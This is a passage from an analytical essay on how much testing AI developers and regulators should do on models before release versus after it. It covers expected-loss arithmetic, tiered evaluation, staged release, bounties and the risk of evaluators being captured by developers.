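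If withdrawing the model would prevent half the loss, early testing can save at most 250 units instead of 500. Each early week then saves half as much, so the developer should end early testing sooner. If instead the chance of a grave flaw falls to 0.5%, the expected loss is only 50 units, and even the first early week saves just 2.5 units, less than the 5 it would save after release. In this example, early testing is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1%. Only the product of probability and harm matters, so a 0.5% chance of 100,000 units of harm again justifies 32 weeks of early testing.

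The last row could describe an open-weight model, since testers' later findings can't fix the copies people already have. In the row about the developer's response, early testing is worth less because the developer ignores half of its evaluators' warnings. Doing less early testing might be a sensible response, but a regulator with the power to stop a release could restore the lost value with the same number of testers.

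The arithmetic leaves out any losses from delaying the model. It also treats a 5% chance of disaster as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size, though most people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid the risk. In reality, later weeks of testing would become less productive, just as early ones do. A virologist and a hobbyist would also find different flaws in a week of testing, and the developer couldn't move most outside testing to an earlier date because it doesn't pay those testers. The public's free testing after release is a reason to spend more of the paid weeks before release than the example suggests, at least on flaws that the public would find anyway.

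The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a grave flaw is. Testing itself provides most of the evidence, so it makes sense to start with quick tests and do more if they turn up something worrying. The AI Security Institute has described a pilot scheme of this kind with three levels. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If they suggest a marked increase in some dangerous ability, people spend one to two weeks on closer tests, including new ways to attack the model. A large jump or a worrying result leads to several weeks of work by experts, which can include trials of how much the model helps people with a task. The institute regards it as an open question how often the automated tests miss a danger that the longer tests would have found. If they miss dangers often, the scheme saves effort partly by skipping tests that were needed.

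### Which flaws to look for first

The example treats all grave flaws as one. A developer or government that has to choose what to look for could use five criteria:

| Criterion | Test more before release if | Leave more until afterwards if |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | One case could kill many people | Each case does little harm |
| Reversibility | Nobody could recall the model or undo the harm | The developer can repair the model before much harm builds up |
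| Size of the capability jump | The model can do important things that earlier ones couldn't | The model is close to one that people have used safely for months |
| Visibility | Only a specialist would recognise the flaw | Ordinary users would notice and report it |
| Skill needed | Finding it takes a laboratory, secret knowledge or weeks of work | Anyone with an account could find it |

Help with a biological weapon belongs in the left-hand column on nearly every count, and needless refusals belong in the right-hand one. Other flaws have features from both columns. Grok's sexualised images were easy to see and took no skill to find, but the victims couldn't undo the harm. In such cases, how serious and reversible the harm is should count for more than how easy the flaw is to see. A flaw that anybody could find also takes little effort to find before release. If the testers in the example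 worked 20 times as fast, they would need less than five weeks before release to have a 99% chance of catching the grave flaw.

Less early testing can also make sense when a danger is very hard to test for. If the testers worked at a fifth of the original speed, even their first week before release would save no more than a week afterwards, so the best amount of early testing would be zero. A team with no realistic way to test for a danger would do better to develop a test, or to limit who can use the model while the danger remains unknown, than to spend weeks on ineffective testing.

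The capability jump matters because it affects the probability of a grave flaw. The institute has used the computing power spent on training as one rough sign of which models to test, though it admits this could miss some. GLM-5.3, for example, shared a base model with GLM-5.2 but was much better at hacking. Evaluators should therefore judge the jump from quick tests of the model itself. However, a small jump does not rule out a serious flaw. The GPT-4o update had one despite hardly any jump in capability.

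Neither stage of testing is well suited to catching harm that builds up over months of private conversation. Testers before release don't have months, and a few more weeks wouldn't be enough. Outside testers after release can't see the conversations, so a bug bounty wouldn't catch this harm either. The comparison with drugs is most useful here, because doctors and regulators have learned to follow patients for years and compare them with similar people who didn't take the drug. Researchers could study chatbot users in a similar way if developers shared the necessary data and users agreed.

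Being able to reverse a decision can also be a disadvantage. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities whose effects appear only once they are under way and which are difficult to reverse. They find that, under some conditions, a regulator does better by promising not to reconsider its decision. Such a promise might suit a merger, which is very hard to undo, but it would be a bad idea for a hosted model that the developer can switch off within hours.

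### Arrangements that combine the stages

A developer can release an AI model in stages instead of all at once. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses staged release as two decisions by a regulator. The regulator first decides whether the developer may offer the model to everyone or must start with a limited group of users. It then looks at what happened and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

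In the model, this policy achieves the best result for society, even if developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator can't tell what the developer really believes. Making the developer pay for any harm works less well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. The policy depends on being able to reverse the limited release, because nothing learned from that release can help if the harm is permanent.

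Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first few users are especially informative. For instance, if a million users would certainly reveal a problem, 1% of them (10,000 users) might have a 10% chance of revealing it. This is plausible for common problems. But a rare flaw that appears at random has roughly the same small chance of appearing with each user, so 1% of the users would reveal it only about 1% as often. A small first stage is therefore a good way to discover that a model is generally unsafe, but it is likely to miss rare failures, even terrible ones.

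The economists see Project Glasswing as a real example of their first stage. But its main purpose was to let partners repair their software, and the partners were not representative of the public. An organisation that maintains an operating system can learn a great deal about how well a model hacks, but it won't find out how the model talks to a lonely 15-year-old. Partner access is most useful when the partners know the danger in question well and are willing to report bad news about a company they do business with, as Amazon was.

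An open bounty before launch, like Anthropic's public demo in February 2025, brings in a more varied group of testers while the developer can still change its safeguards. If the developer puts the new safeguards on an older model, as Anthropic did ahead of Fable 5's launch, the testers learn nothing about how the new model behaves. This setup works much better for finding jailbreaks than for finding bad advice.

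Evaluators who keep their access after launch can repeat the same tests on every update. They have already built their tools and know the model's weak points, so a second assessment should take much less work than the first. Guaranteed access for, say, two years would also make it easier for them to publish an unwelcome result, since they wouldn't need the developer's goodwill to keep their access during that time, though they would still have to think about renewal at the end.

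Customers can test too, if their contracts allow it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that was about to buy an AI product under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it, until the school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies have to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it and monitor it afterwards. A hospital or agency that tests a product this way adds a check between the developer's release and its own use, in the setting where a failure would matter. Ho and colleagues want continuing evaluation of this kind to replace one-off tests, and see independence and funding as the main obstacles.

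None of these arrangements covers a model that only the developer's staff use. Testing of such a model has to start before internal use. But a company may create dozens of internal versions for each one it releases, and outsiders can't examine them all thoroughly. A reasonable compromise would be to run quick automated tests on each major version and a full assessment when one clearly surpasses its predecessors. The AI Security Institute has similarly suggested new tests whenever a model in training overtakes the best existing ones.

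### Objections to testing more before release

Developers object most often to delay, and delay does reduce the best amount of early testing. Suppose each week's delay costs 20 units in the example and eight testers work at the same time. Each early tester-week then costs an extra 2.5 units, and the best amount of early testing falls from 32 tester-weeks to 24, or three calendar weeks. With 32 testers working at the same time, it would be about 30 tester-weeks, completed in less than one calendar week. Having more testers work at once is therefore a better first response to the cost of delay than leaving them out.

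Henry and colleagues offer a better version of the objection. They find that the standards for both approval and withdrawal should be more lenient if a product greatly benefits people other than its buyers, and they give Covid vaccines as an example. An AI model that speeds up medical research might also qualify. However, in the main version of their model, harm builds up steadily while the product is on the market, so withdrawal always prevents some of it. Their conclusion is much less convincing for an AI model that might help someone cause a catastrophe in its first week.

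Early testing also costs money every time, whether or not the model is dangerous. If only two of 100 releases would cause serious trouble, 98 of the assessments will find nothing important. Shavell makes this point about the cost of regulation, and it is a good reason not to fully assess every minor update. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, because few companies make them and the possible losses are very large.

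A passed test can make people less careful. In the example, if the testers spend their 32 weeks on the model and find nothing, the chance that it has a grave flaw falls from 5% to about 1%, which still leaves an expected loss of roughly 100 units. If the developer then relaxes its monitoring, or customers use the model for work they wouldn't otherwise have trusted it with, some of the benefit of testing is lost. Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing what they didn't test and how likely they were to miss something. Skipping the test would leave the chance of a grave flaw at 5%, and customers might trust the model anyway.

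The risk that developers will capture their evaluators is harder to address, because developers choose those evaluators, and this matters more as more effort goes into early testing. Post-release testing is a partial remedy because it checks the evaluators as well as the model. If outsiders keep finding serious flaws within days in models that one testing laboratory has approved, that laboratory is unlucky, badly equipped or too lenient with developers. Someone would have to record these results, and it would take years to collect enough cases of grave flaws. The method could work much sooner for minor flaws.

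The shortage of skilled evaluators may be the most practical obstacle, since money can't quickly produce experienced virologists or jailbreakers. Suppose specialists have only 32 weeks to divide between two models that are each as risky as the one in the example. Spending 16 weeks on each gives them a 55% chance of catching each model's flaw and saves about 550 units, compared with about 400 if they spend all their time on one. This suggests spreading scarce specialists over all the risky models, provided that the first week is the most productive, as the formula assumes. But an evaluator may spend the first two weeks getting the software to work. If it takes three weeks to find anything beyond the obvious, it would be better to examine the three or four most dangerous models properly than to spend two weeks on each of ten.
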